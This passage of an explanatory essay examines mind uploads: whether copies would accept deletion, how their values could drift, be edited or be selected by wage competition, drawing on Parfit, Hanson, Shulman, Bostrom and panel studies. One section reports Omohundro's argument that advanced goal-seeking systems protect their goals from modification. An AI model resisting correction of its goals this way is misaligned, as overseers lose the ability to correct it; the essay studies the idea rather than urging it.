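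The corrections Marta's copy makes to the report are like that letter. On this view, the copy loses only an hour's memory when it is deleted. Hanson thought some uploads would regard this as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party, while many people would regard it as death and turn down the work.

The comparison with the pill is inexact, because the man who takes it falls asleep and wakes in the morning with the same brain. When engineers delete the copy, that run of the program stops for good, and the Marta in the garden never saw the report. Someone who thinks survival requires the same brain or the same stream of experience could take the pill without worry and still refuse deletion.

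In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, a machine makes a replica of him without destroying him. Parfit is about to die of a heart attack, while the replica will live for another forty years. When Parfit pinches himself, the replica feels nothing. He grants that if the replica is not him, it is natural to think this prospect is almost as bad as ordinary death, but he denies that it is. Many people would find that hard to believe, especially if they were the one about to die.

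These views also differ on how the copy's objection should change over time. If deletion is death, the copy has a strong reason to object from its first minute. If deletion is a loss of memory, the reason is weak after an hour and grows as the copy acquires friends, skills and plans that no other Marta has. After ten years, even an upload who accepted Parfit's view might resist, because deletion would erase so much.

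The upload's answer could depend as much on when it is asked as on which view it holds. At noon Marta may sincerely agree to the arrangement, since one of her two futures goes on. At ten to one the copy may beg for more time. Its values need not have changed during the hour, because the same wish to survive now refers only to the copy. An employer with Marta's consent from noon would therefore be unwise to assume that he also has the copy's.

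A copy might also accept deletion while believing that it would die. Shulman compares it to a soldier who is willing to die for her country, and who might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Similarly, Marta's copy might care mainly that Tom is not left alone, and know that he won't be. In the blog essay *What counts as death*, the writer also judges teleportation by what would become of life projects and relationships, and reports probably not fearing death in the way most people do. Economic competition would favour uploads who accept deletion. The same attitudes would hold together Shulman's "superorganisms", groups of related uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

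### How philosophers answer

Parfit's views are influential, but philosophers disagree even about a simpler case, in which a teletransporter destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere from new matter. In 2009 the PhilPapers Survey asked professional philosophers whether the traveller survives or dies. Carroll (2009) reported in *Who Are You?* that 337 of the 931 respondents accepted or leaned towards survival, 290 accepted or leaned towards death, and 304 gave another answer. The organisers repeated the question in 2020 and added one about uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces a person's brain.

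| Case and respondents | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, 2009 | 36.1% | 31.1% | 32.6% |
| Teletransporter, 2020, departments comparable to those of 2009 | 36.0% | 34.3% | 29.7% |
| Teletransporter, 2020, all respondents | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Uploading, 2020, all respondents | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

Opinion on the teletransporter barely changed in eleven years. The figure for death among all respondents was larger in 2020 partly because it covers a broader group of philosophers and partly because it leaves out those who skipped the question or did not know the case. Fewer philosophers thought that people would survive uploading than thought they would survive teletransportation. Those who thought that people would survive one tended to think that they would survive the other (the correlation was 0.65). Some evidently think that an emulation lacks something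 that a new body of flesh would have, but the survey did not ask what.

These figures are only a rough guide to how uploads would feel about deletion. As Carroll points out, the 2009 question said only "Teletransporter (new matter): survival or death?", so respondents may have imagined different machines. More importantly, Shulman notes that the question covers only a person's "descendants", such as the traveller who steps out at the other end, and not "copy-siblings", who come from a common ancestor. At ten to one, Marta's copy has no descendant, only a sibling in the garden. A philosopher could consistently hold that the traveller survives and the copy dies, so probably fewer would accept deletion calmly than chose survival.

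On the other hand, uploads would not be a random sample of philosophers. As long as scanning destroys the brain, most healthy volunteers will presumably expect to survive it, and their uploads will start with the same belief. That belief might not comfort them much at ten to one, just as many people who believe that flying is safe are still nervous during take-off.

### Whether copies would come to care for one another

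One might object that copies would not stay rivals for long. No two people have ever had as much in common as the two Martas. Each knows what the other is ashamed of and what would cheer her up, and they have the same daughter to worry about.

Hanson expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. He thought an upload in a family of a million would try especially hard to be different, including in its values. In support, he claimed that identical twins who live together differ more than twins reared apart, but he cited no study. Twins are also a loose comparison because, unlike copies of an adult, they don't start with the same adult memories.

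Even if copies did grow fond of each other, ordinary affection might not be enough to prevent a fight. Say that life with Tom is worth 10 to whichever Marta has it and that starting afresh is worth 2. The copy is sure that she could win the house and Tom in court, at a cost of 1 to each of them. Let *w* be the weight she gives to the other Marta's welfare, where 0 means that she ignores it and 1 means that she counts it equally with her own. If she sues, she ends up with 9 and the other Marta with 1, which she values at 9 + *w*. If she gives way, she has 2 and the other has 10, which she values at 2 + 10*w*. She will sue if

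9 + *w* > 2 + 10*w*,

that is, if *w* is less than 7/9, or about 0.78. A copy who cared half as much about the other Marta as about herself would still go to court. Only at *w* = 1 does the conflict disappear altogether, because each then wants only that one of them should have Tom. They could toss a coin, or ask him.

Copies may not come to care about each other that strongly on their own, but Shulman gives a reason why an upload might arrange for it. Suppose A is about to create B and C and cares equally about both. A's preferences are then likely to be best satisfied if B and C care equally about one another. In the example, the two Martas have a total of 12 points of welfare if they settle peacefully and 10 if they go to court. Before the copying, Marta expects to have both futures, so she would want to avoid losing those 2 points, whichever copy won.

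Even perfect copies won't inherit Marta's equal concern for them both if she cares about them because both are her future selves. Each copy will care about its own future selves, and the other copy is not one of them, so the equal concern disappears at the moment of copying. To preserve it, Marta would have to come to care, before the copying, about everyone descended from the Marta of that morning. Both copies would then care about the same people, just as they both want the same cure for motor neurone disease.

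Shulman thinks uploads could use psychological training for this, refined by experiments on copies. Nobody knows how well it would work. Before the copying, Marta might do better to sign a contract that binds both copies to draw lots. The law could also give copies a practical reason to look after one another. Hanson suggested holding every copy responsible for any copy's crimes, with fines that a family could insure against.

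Shulman's argument also applies only to an upload who cares equally about both copies. If Marta thinks that only the copy who stays in her present body will be her, the argument doesn't apply to her. She might prefer the other copy to be devoted to her and expect nothing in return.

Concern between copies also would not extend to anyone else. Before the copying, the landlord could train himself to count his copy's interests equally with his own. He could then trust the copy as his manager, and neither would cheat the other, but both would still be greedy toward their tenants.

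## How an upload's values could change with time, experience and editing

An upload that starts with its original's values could still lose them later, even if it never had to compete with anyone. Computers can detect and correct damaged data, so the upload's file need not decay. But as Finnveden and colleagues point out, error correction guarantees only that a program runs correctly. An upload that runs correctly would still learn, and learning could change its values. They describe human values as a combination of many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. If that is right, an upload has no separate file of values that engineers could protect while the rest of its mind learns.

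### Causes an upload would inherit

Finnveden and colleagues suspect that the usual causes of value drift in people (ageing, bodily condition, social pressure, and new information or arguments) exist at least partly because they once helped people to leave descendants. Evolution gave people simpler goals, such as food, status and company, rather than a desire for as many descendants as possible. The most useful mix of these goals differed between the young and the old, or the starving and the well fed. An upload would inherit the mechanisms that adjust this mix, even though they would no longer help it to leave descendants.

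Ageing would probably change an upload's values less than a person's, because engineers could leave physical decline out of the model. But people's values change with age partly because of events such as marrying, having children and retiring, and an upload would live through many events too. Bodily condition would affect an upload's values only through simulated signals such as cortisol, so whoever sets those signals would control this cause of change.

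Social pressure might be stronger for uploads than it is for people. A nurse whose colleagues care only about freeing beds can go home to a family who disagree with them. A fast upload would find it hard to keep up that kind of outside contact. If Marta runs at a thousand times human speed and Tom takes ten seconds to answer a question, she waits nearly three hours for the answer. Her daily company would have to be other fast uploads, and her employer might choose them.

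New information and arguments are the hardest cause of value change to remove, since an upload that learned nothing would soon be useless for most work. Most endorsed changes also come from them, so an upload that shut them out would keep its mistakes too.

### How much values change in adult life

Few researchers have followed the same adults' values for long. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, most such studies last between three months and three years.

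One of the longer studies, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022), followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. It measured seven times how much each person cared about nine broad values, such as security, power and benevolence. The average correlation between a person's ranking of the values in 2008 and their ranking in 2020 was 0.61, where 1 would mean that the order had not changed. It was 0.64 among baby boomers and 0.48 among millennials, the youngest group.

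Leijen and colleagues also checked whether people who cared more than others about a given value still did so later. The average correlation was 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the whole twelve years.

The correlation was already down to 0.53 after the first year. Careless answers and passing moods probably account for most of that drop. People in the study by Park and colleagues gave different answers even two weeks apart. If lasting changes of mind had caused the whole drop and continued at the same pace, the correlation would have been almost zero by 2020. The fall from 0.53 to 0.44 over the next eleven years, about a sixth, is a better guide to real change.

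A correlation also misses any change that people share. If everyone came to value security more by the same amount, the correlation would stay the same. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, therefore looked at average shifts in two German panels. One covered 1,209 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers over 18 years, and the other covered 19,566 people from the general population over 26 years. Values kept changing until about the age of forty. People came to care more about others' welfare and about a safe, orderly life, and less about success and power. In the Dutch data, too, most of the change in averages was among the youngest, and the oldest generation's averages did not change.

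Personality seems about as stable. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports an average correlation of 0.56 over six years for five traits in 244 students. The students' average agreeableness rose by 0.72 of a standard deviation, a shared change that the correlation again doesn't show.

An upload that lives for a few decades in roughly ordinary circumstances would therefore probably keep most of the original person's values, especially if that person was middle-aged when scanned.

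### From decades to millennia

Uploads might live much longer than humans do. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that a typical upload runs at a thousand times human speed, so it would experience a thousand years in one calendar year. The first uploads would probably be far slower, but even at human speed an upload could outlive any human.

Researchers find it hard to track personality over even one human lifetime. For *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (2016), Harris, Brett and colleagues went back to a group of 1,208 Scots whose teachers had rated their characters at about fourteen. Only 174 took part 63 years later, and this time the participants and people who knew them well gave the ratings.

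Even perfect data from one lifetime would be consistent with very different predictions about ten lifetimes. Twelve years of surveys are too few to show whether the Dutch correlation would keep falling or level off. If it kept falling by a sixth every eleven years, it would drop below 0.01 within 250 years, and a person's values at thirty would be almost no help in predicting her values at 280. But if people only fluctuate around settled values, the correlation might level off at about 0.4 and stay there permanently.

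Rare changes are also a problem because they accumulate. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that an upload has a 0.1 per cent chance in each subjective year of a lasting change in a fundamental value. Ines's upload might stop minding whether people die alone, for example. The chance that no such change has happened after *n* subjective years is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37 per cent after 1,000 years. An upload running at a thousandfold speed would live through those 1,000 years in one calendar year, by the end of which at least one of its fundamental values would probably have changed.

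| Chance of a lasting change per subjective year | No change after 100 years (five weeks at thousandfold speed) | After 1,000 years (one year) | After 10,000 years (ten years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 37% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |

It matters a great deal which row is right, but surveys are a poor way to find out. At 0.1 per cent a year, about 19 of the 1,599 Dutch participants would have had such a change in twelve years. That is too few to affect the correlations much, and their answers would look the same as those of people who had filled in the form on a bad day.

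The calculation also assumes that the chance of a change is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. If the chance falls with age, the upload is much more likely to keep its values. For example, if the chance is 0.1 per cent a year in the first century and halves in every century after that, the upload has about an 82 per cent chance of never changing, however long it lives. But one change could also make others more likely. An upload that no longer minds patients dying alone may soon see less reason to telephone their families.

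Independence matters even more for a lineage. If a thousand copies of Ines each have an independent 37 per cent chance of keeping her concern for a thousand years, about 370 will still have it at the end. If they all read the same news, do the same work and talk mainly to each other, they may change together, and there could be a 63 per cent chance that none of them still has it.

### Whether old minds stiffen

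Hanson thinks minds change less as they get older, though his reasons concern skill more than values. In *The Age of Em*, he argues that brains become inflexible as they adapt to particular environments, so that within a few subjective centuries uploads can no longer compete with younger ones and have to retire. His blog post *More Than Death, Fear Decay* extends this to firms and computer programs, which, like brains, adapt by changing their own structure and become harder to adapt as the changes accumulate. He expected copies of fresh scans of young people to replace the old uploads. For similar reasons, he doubts that anyone will soon build an eternal mind that improves itself indefinitely and preserves its values.

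If he is right, few uploads would work long enough to reach the right-hand side of the table. At a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of change, an upload that retired at 300 would have about a 74 per cent chance of never having changed. But an upload with a stiff mind may still not be faithful to its original values. Ines's upload might keep her concern for the dying but apply it badly, because it still pictured the wards of three centuries earlier. The upload that replaced it would also come from a young person, and the panel studies found most change among the young.

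Some readers of Hanson's blog rejected his explanation. In the discussion *Can you think of exceptions?*, one reader blamed mental decline on cell ageing. The reader argued that plaques build up and neurons die in old brains, and that muscle and liver cells also decline without having learned anything. The reply was that cell ageing might not explain all of the decline, and that any system with an architecture should suffer as it adapts. Nobody could settle the matter, because no human brain has ever gained centuries of experience without ageing.

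If cell ageing is what steadies people's values, as the objector claims, an upload built without it might remain as impressionable as on the day of the scan. It would then be reasonable to assume that its values have the same chance of changing every year. The Dutch and German panels can't be used to test this claim, because older participants have not only older cells but also more experience and usually more settled lives, and any of these could keep their values steady. If a settled life is the cause, an upload that had to start a new career every twenty years might never develop steady values.

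### Strange surroundings, simulated drugs and edits

The participants in these panels also lived in familiar countries, in human bodies, among people who aged as they did. An upload might spend a century in a virtual office where half of its colleagues are copies that share its childhood memories. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that testers could investigate a person's real motives by leaving some digital copies of the person in various environments for years, giving others drugs, and directly altering the simulated chemistry of others.

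The methods that could reveal an upload's motives could also change them. A simulated drug, unlike the drugs that Parkinson's patients take, could act on one type of receptor in one region for as long as the program ran, without nausea or any other warning. After a terrible month on the ward, Ines's upload might even ask for such a drug to relieve its distress, and the drug could also reduce its concern for the dying.

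Direct editing could change an upload's values more than time or experience would. In *Embracing competitive developments*, Koene, a neuroscientist who campaigns for brain emulation, argues that an emulation would give access to every operation underlying a mind, so people could experiment on it and gradually change even its reward functions, which determine what it finds rewarding. He also warns that human intelligence may depend on such a delicate balance that most changes would endanger survival, and that a mind with no fixed purpose could become passive or kill itself. He bases this on general principles rather than experiments. If he is right, badly edited uploads would tend to fail visibly, and the more worrying edits would be small ones that left uploads able to work.

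Hanson assumed that brains would remain too poorly understood for engineers to make more than a limited set of useful tweaks. If so, they couldn't completely redesign someone's values, but they could still change them by accident. Engineers who know that a tweak improves concentration, but not why, would struggle to tell what else it does.

Added mental parts could change an upload's values without changing the original brain model. A part that did arithmetic would probably be harmless. But suppose Ines's upload gets a part that reads all the patients' records and points out those who could leave hospital soonest. The upload still cares about people who are dying alone, but it rarely notices one. After fifty years, its habits and friendships have formed around the patients it does notice, and removing the part might not bring the old concern back.

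### Whether an upload would guard its values

One might expect an upload to resist changes to its values. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system will protect its goals from modification. Such a system judges every option by its current goals, including the option of letting someone change them. It refuses because a future self with different goals would usually do less to achieve the current ones.

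*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot that wants only to play chess. Suppose it plays a hundred games a day, and someone offers to make it want to play checkers too, after which it would play fifty games of each. The altered robot would be perfectly satisfied with that. But the current robot has to decide, and because it cares only about chess, the change would, in its view, halve the value of every future day.

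He allows for exceptions when refusing a change would be even worse for the present goals. A very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that keep some of its old ones to avoid being destroyed. Similarly, if an upload like Marta can't pay for her hardware, she may agree to an edit that makes her love dull work, because she could still look after her daughter after the edit but not if she were deleted.

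The argument fits chess robots better than people. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) deals with conflicting goals by combining them in a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a single score. For a robot that likes both chess and checkers, the function would set how much checkers is worth a game of chess. People don't have such settled weights. Suppose Marta is jealous but also thinks her jealousy is unfair to Tom. She would gladly have the jealousy removed on a calm Sunday, but on a night when Tom comes home at three, she might prefer to keep it and remove her scruple about it. Either way, she would be protecting one of her values against another. People usually live with both because they can't delete either. An upload with editing tools could make the choice permanent, and what it became might depend on when it chose.

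People also seek out changes in their values. A woman may have a child although she expects motherhood to alter what she cares about, and a student may go to university hoping to come back with better opinions. Omohundro's argument can accommodate these cases if we say that the student's real goal is to have good values, whatever they turn out to be. Finnveden and colleagues similarly note that some values give reasons against making them permanent. But the argument then predicts much less, because an agent can guard a goal that allows for its own revision for a century and still end up wanting things that would have astonished it at the start.

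An agent also can't refuse a change it doesn't see coming. The law student who joined the bank never chose to stop despising money. So an upload would probably refuse an edit that would stop it loving its daughter, but it would be bad at protecting its values from forty years of small adjustments.

### When the concepts in a goal change

Even an agent that successfully guards a goal may no longer know what the goal means. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its picture of the world. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its new picture of the world may contain nothing that its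 goal refers to.

De Blanc proposes translating states in the new ontology into states in the old one, which the agent's utility function *U* already scores. A function φ matches each new state to one or more old states, so the agent can score a new state by applying φ and then *U*. He chooses φ, and a second function that maps old states to new ones, so that the two ontologies' predictions about the results of actions and the agent's observations match as closely as possible.

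De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places, A to D, and wants to stand at the right-hand end, D. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best translation his program found matched the new places 1, 2, 4 and 5 to A, B, C and D, and split place 3 about evenly between B and C. The agent should therefore go to place 5, the new right-hand end, which is what most people would say.

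The method gives a less obvious answer if the agent had wanted to stand at C. In the old corridor, C was both third from the left and next to the right-hand end, but in the new one these are different places. De Blanc's translation would give place 4, next to the right-hand end, a full score and place 3 about half, though the agent might have wanted to be third from the left. We can't tell which it wanted from its old picture of the world, because both descriptions fit C there. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too demanding for large ontologies, and he notes that humans face such crises too.

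Uploads would face questions about what their values mean from their first day, because copying alters what "I" and "death" refer to. Suppose Ines, who has been uploaded, wants nobody in her district to die alone. A patient's body is failing while his upload, made the week before, sits beside the bed. If he has survived as the upload, perhaps nobody is dying. If he hasn't, he may still have company, or he may be alone with a machine that remembers his life. Each reading fits everything Ines ever meant by the words. Two copies of her could settle on different readings and act differently for centuries, and it would be hard to say that either had betrayed her.

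### Telling drift from endorsed change

If an upload's values changed, engineers could start a saved state from the year of the scan and ask it whether it endorses the change. Nobody can consult a human being's earlier self this way.

Finnveden and colleagues give three reasons to suspect that new information has made a mind's values drift, and each suggests a test. The first test is whether the later mind's wishes conflict with the original values so plainly that any sensible listener would see it. In the second, the earlier mind hears a short but faithful account of what the later mind wants, or of how it reasons, and judges whether the later mind has broken a rule that the earlier one never wanted broken. In the third, several copies of the earlier mind hear the same facts and arguments in different orders. If their conclusions depend on the order, and they themselves think it shouldn't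 matter, something other than the arguments has influenced them.

These tests can disagree. Suppose Ines believed at the time of her scan that a nurse must never lie to a dying patient. Two hundred subjective years later, her upload tells a confused old man that his wife is on her way, although she died long ago. This is drift by the contradiction test. It is also drift by the summary test, because the saved Ines is appalled when she hears a summary. Engineers then start twenty more copies of the saved Ines and give each copy the cases the upload has met, in a different order. Nineteen of them conclude that the lie is right, so the change looks like something Ines would have endorsed by the order test.

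The definition of endorsed change favours the nineteen because they have learned and reflected, while Ines, who is appalled, has heard only a summary. Finnveden and colleagues warn that a summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible, so they think the earlier mind should need very strong grounds to declare the later one wrong.

But the order test isn't enough by itself. If engineers gave all twenty copies a simulated dopamine agonist, nearly all of them might come to love gambling, whatever order they heard the arguments in, and their agreement would show only that the drug worked. The engineers also need to know whether Ines would count what happened to the copies as learning. They could ask the saved Ines in advance which influences she would trust, and she would presumably accept arguments and refuse the drug. She might find it much harder to decide about two hundred years of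 night shifts, which could teach a nurse when a lie is kind or just wear down her objection to lying.

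## Which human values would spread when minds can be copied

Selection could change the mix of values among uploads even if every copy were perfect. Suppose a hospital runs one upload of Ines and one of Karl, another nurse. Ines's upload will agree to be copied only if the copies get time to sit with patients' families. Karl's upload asks only for work. The managers make nine copies of Karl's upload and none of Ines's. The share of the hospital's uploads with Ines's concern for the dying falls from half to one in eleven.

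Hanson argued in 1994 that fast, cheap copying would make selection a powerful force in human history again. His argument is mostly about wages.

### How far wages would fall

Hanson starts with a single upload, a contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. A lender offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which means its wage must cover its costs and leave it enough to live on by its own standards. The copy needs no savings and can begin life in debt for its own hardware, as long as it would still be glad to exist after making the repayments.

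So she agrees to a copy when

*w* ≥ *c* + *m*,

where *w* is the yearly wage the copy can expect, *c* is the yearly cost of its hardware and loan, and *m* is the least it would need on top of that to find life worth having. If she would enjoy the company of copies, she will settle for a little less. If she fears that they will undercut her, she will hold out for more.

Each copy can follow the same reasoning and make another copy. Every new lawyer lowers the wage slightly, and copying stops only when the wage reaches *c* + *m* for the capable upload with the lowest *m*. Most uploads could reject this reasoning without changing the result, because the few who accept it can fill the market with their copies.

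Suppose employers spend £12 million a year on contract lawyers whatever the wage, so a lower wage means more jobs. At first, 150 human lawyers earn £80,000 each. Then three equally able lawyers, Olga, Dev and Ruth, become uploads. Each of them has to pay £5,000 a year for hardware and loan repayments. Olga wants time and money for her music, and would think a copy's life worth having only if it had another £55,000 a year on top of that. Dev would need another £20,000. Ruth likes drafting contracts more than anything else and would need another £4,000.

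| Wage | Posts | Who would agree to more copies if the wage fell any further |
|---|---|---|
| £80,000 | 150 | Olga, Dev and Ruth |
| £60,000 | 200 | Dev and Ruth |
| £25,000 | 480 | Ruth |
| £9,000 | 1,333 | nobody |

By the end, there are nearly nine times as many contract lawyers as at the start, and almost all of them are copies of Ruth. The human lawyers and the copies of Olga and Dev have moved to other trades or live on their savings. Ruth is no better at law than Olga or Dev, and her copies have the jobs because of what she wants out of life. If accountants still earn £40,000, some of her copies will borrow money to retrain as accountants.

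The wage falls to £9,000 only if Ruth's copies compete with one another. Hanson thought that some families of copies might centralise decisions about copying to control prices. Ruth's family could stop at about 480 copies and keep the wage just under £25,000, at which Dev still wouldn't compete. Hanson allowed for this in an interview with Gizmodo, where he said he expected the wage for a job to fall to the cost of the hardware, plus a share of the cost of training, plus whatever it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the job. Ruth's copies might therefore be fairly well off, but they would still fill the trade.

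None of this could begin while an upload needed 10,000 or more AI processors, because *c* alone would far exceed what any lawyer earns. But if hardware became cheap, *c* would shrink for everyone, and the differences in *m*, which come from people's values, would determine who got the jobs.

Wages could stop falling because no capable upload thinks copies are worth making for less, as happens with Ruth at £9,000. They could also stop at subsistence, where a further cut would reduce workers' productivity so much that they couldn't afford even the lower standard of living. Hanson did not expect people's values to hold wages up for long. Lenders want to be repaid, so they would look for capable people with what he called "the most extreme and pliable values". A lender who found an equally good lawyer with an *m* of £500 could put all 1,333 copies of Ruth out of work.

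### What a successful lineage would want

Hanson thought that people who love the idea of having many copies of themselves would be numerous for a while and then lose out, because copies cost money and a lineage that makes them without having work for them can afford fewer later. A lineage that is too reluctant to copy also falls behind, because it passes up good investments. Over many rounds of copying, selection favours the values that lead a lineage to earn the highest long-run return on everything it pays for, including copies, training and rest.

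Uploads could still live above bare subsistence, because some comforts may raise output. If Ruth's copies make fewer mistakes on Monday after a free Sunday, a lineage that gives them Sundays off will outcompete one that doesn't. Pleasures that cost more than they add to output would disappear. Olga's music might survive if it made her a better lawyer, but probably not if it cost £55,000 a year.

Selection would also act on attitudes to risk. Suppose a new copy has a one in ten chance of finding work, and copies that find it earn back twenty times what they cost. Most people would hate to be that copy, since it will probably run out of money and lose its hardware. But a lineage that makes a thousand such copies, with independent chances, can expect to double its money, while one that stakes its whole fortune on a single such chance will probably be ruined. Hanson therefore expected selection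 to favour uploads who are roughly neutral about risk in the long run but judge short-term results on a logarithmic scale, so that halving the lineage's wealth is as bad as doubling it is good.

The wish to raise children would spread poorly among uploads, because a child takes decades to train while an adult copy can start work at once. Hanson nevertheless thought it might be the hardest human value to change in uploads.

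### How quickly a small advantage adds up

Suppose one type of upload makes up 1 per cent of the population and doubles in number every 30 days, while the rest double every 33 days. After *t* days, the ratio of the faster type to the rest is

(1/99) × 2^(*t*/30 − *t*/33) = (1/99) × 2^(*t*/330).

The two groups are equal in size when 2^(*t*/330) = 99, which happens after about 2,188 days, or six years. After twelve years, the faster type makes up 99 per cent of the population.

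No population could grow like this for six years, because the faster type would double 73 times, multiplying its numbers by almost 10²². Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light would gain resources only in proportion to the square of the time, so an exponentially growing population would outrun them. Hanson (1998), in a mailing-list message titled *Re: overpopulation*, similarly argued that once the fastest possible growth is fast enough, its exact speed makes little difference, because other things limit the actual rate. But selection does not need overall growth. In the example, the faster type gains about 6.5 per cent on the rest every 30 days. If it kept that advantage in a population of fixed size, with new copies replacing old ones, it would still make up half the population after six years.

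A human group with the same advantage, but doubling every 30 years while the rest of the population doubles every 33, would need about 2,200 years to grow from 1 per cent to half of the total. Hanson gives the example of the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who averaged nine children per family for a century. In principle such a group could come to dominate the population, but he thought the world was changing too fast for human evolution to catch up. Bostrom similarly describes people as in evolutionary disequilibrium. If men's desires fitted their present opportunities to reproduce, they would donate as much sperm as they could.

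The outcome depends on how many rounds of copying take place before something else changes the world. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the economy to double at least every year and perhaps every day, and he thinks the era of uploads might last only a year or two of calendar time before another great change. In two years, a type with the 30-day doubling time would grow only from 1 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. If it doubled every day and its rivals every 1.1 days, it would reach 50 per cent in 73 days. Unless copying is extremely fast, then, small differences between uploads would matter less than large ones, and especially less than the initial choice of whom to copy.

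Value drift could also outpace selection. An upload running at a thousand times human speed lives through 82 years in 30 days. If it has a 0.1 per cent chance per subjective year of losing the value that gives it its advantage, about 8 per cent of the faster type would lose that value every 30 days, more than the 6.5 per cent the type gains. The type would then fail to spread unless its makers kept making new copies from an early saved state.

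### Whose brains employers would copy

According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects that a few hundred to perhaps a thousand people would supply all the uploads in the economy. Most would be among the most productive people alive, and each could have billions or even trillions of copies. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Econlib reproduces, he explains that exceptional ability would stop being scarce, because the best worker would be as easy to copy as any other. Clever people would no longer earn much more than others, and employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. The book also predicts that employers would usually copy whole teams together, and that most uploads would be 50 or older in subjective years, near their peak productivity.

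Hanson thinks a thousand people would provide all the variety of values the economy needs, but they might not provide all the variety humanity has. If one person in 10,000 holds some conviction, there is about a 90 per cent chance that nobody in a random group of a thousand holds it. Employers would also choose the group for productivity rather than at random. Hanson has said there may well be far more male than female uploads, on the grounds that men now dominate the highest levels of the kinds of achievement employers would look for.

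In an Econlib (2016) post, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that Hanson keeps drawing conclusions from how people typically behave, yet says employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked minority. Caplan asked why employers would not choose the most "robot-like" humans. In another Econlib post, he argued that humans would at first control which brains they copied and the circumstances in which the copies woke, and that most people would feel little sympathy for uploads. He expected a large majority of uploads to be effectively slaves with little personality.

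Hanson expects little slavery. The blogger Scott Alexander summarizes Hanson's reasons in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em*: the rule of law would probably be strong, free workers are more productive, and an employer gains little by enslaving someone who will work for subsistence wages. These reasons suggest that employers wouldn't need slaves, but they don't answer Caplan's question about whom employers would choose. Ruth is free, and she fills the market because she asks for so little. The answer probably depends on the work. An employer might prefer docile uploads for checking invoices, but not for running a laboratory. Hanson also noted in 1994 that a large family of copies might do badly in creative trades because its members think too much alike.

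Some ordinary human tastes could survive because they would cost employers very little. Alexander describes an upload that spends every day on holiday. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies, which work for 24 hours and then end. Every worker remembers a life of leisure and starts the day cheerful, although only one upload in 1,001 is on holiday. Selection would remove people who refuse to be one of the thousand workers, but the love of holidays could remain.

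### When selection leaves the human range

The selection described so far only changes how common existing human values are. Ruth liked drafting contracts before anyone copied her, and lenders can't find a borrower more extreme than the most extreme capable person available. Hanson recognised this limit. He wrote that once the uploads most willing to work for low wages had taken over, further change could come only as fast as individual minds drifted with age or adjusted to extreme circumstances.

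Editing minds could remove the limit. Hanson suggested that someone might do this by using crude methods, such as the equivalent of drugs or even torture, and rerunning the experiment from the same starting point. He did not recommend this, and he suspected that human values were already varied enough to meet demand without it.

Alexander thinks employers would go much further than the small mental tweaks Hanson imagines uploads accepting, such as one to reduce sexual desire. They could give every worker a simulated stimulant that acted only on the brain regions needed for concentration. They could also control the brain's reward system so that an upload felt pleasure only when it worked. Such an upload might never think about anything except its task. No human has ever had a mind like that, but competition would reward the change if it raised output. In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age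 of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander's review accepts nearly all of the book's claims about its main subject, what would happen if cheap uploads were the next great change, and disagrees only on two side topics. But how far employers would alter minds is hard to call a side topic when asking which values would spread.

Bostrom's 2004 paper describes two ways in which competition could destroy what people care about while making society more complex and productive. In one, "The Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to separate an upload's mental abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that fit a common standard work with more partners, so they earn more. An upload that needs to do its accounts rents an arithmetic module instead of keeping its own. Later it rents language, and eventually it hires an executive module to read its goals and manage its life.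 Uploads that do their own thinking because they enjoy it, as some people knit their own cardigans, are less efficient than their competitors and gradually lose out. The result may be a wealthy civilisation with no conscious minds left to benefit from it.

In Bostrom's "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, the workers may still be conscious, but they no longer do anything for its own sake. They have lost activities that give life much of its meaning, such as humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenting. People evolved to enjoy these activities in conditions where the activities helped them leave descendants. In a different economy, the fittest minds might be those that spend every moment on repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

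Joyless work could come about partly by selection within the human range, since some people already care about little except work. Outsourcing requires a new kind of mind. It also requires engineers to understand how a brain's abilities fit together, which the porting method does not teach them, so it should come later than Ruth's takeover of contract law. Bostrom grants that outsourcing may not work at all, because a mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module and executive module so closely that the most efficient unit is about the size of a human mind. He sees no strong reason to expect this, because human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. He uses both scenarios to undermine the assumption that evolution will keep producing things we value because it has done so in the past, but he does not predict either one.

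Human values could change even if minds were copied perfectly. Bostrom notes that new combinations of modules could behave in ways nobody predicted, even if engineers had copied every module without error. Some people alive today would also happily make many copies of themselves, outsource their thinking and give up leisure if it helped them to multiply. If they were among the first uploads, selection could favor their values without any copying errors.

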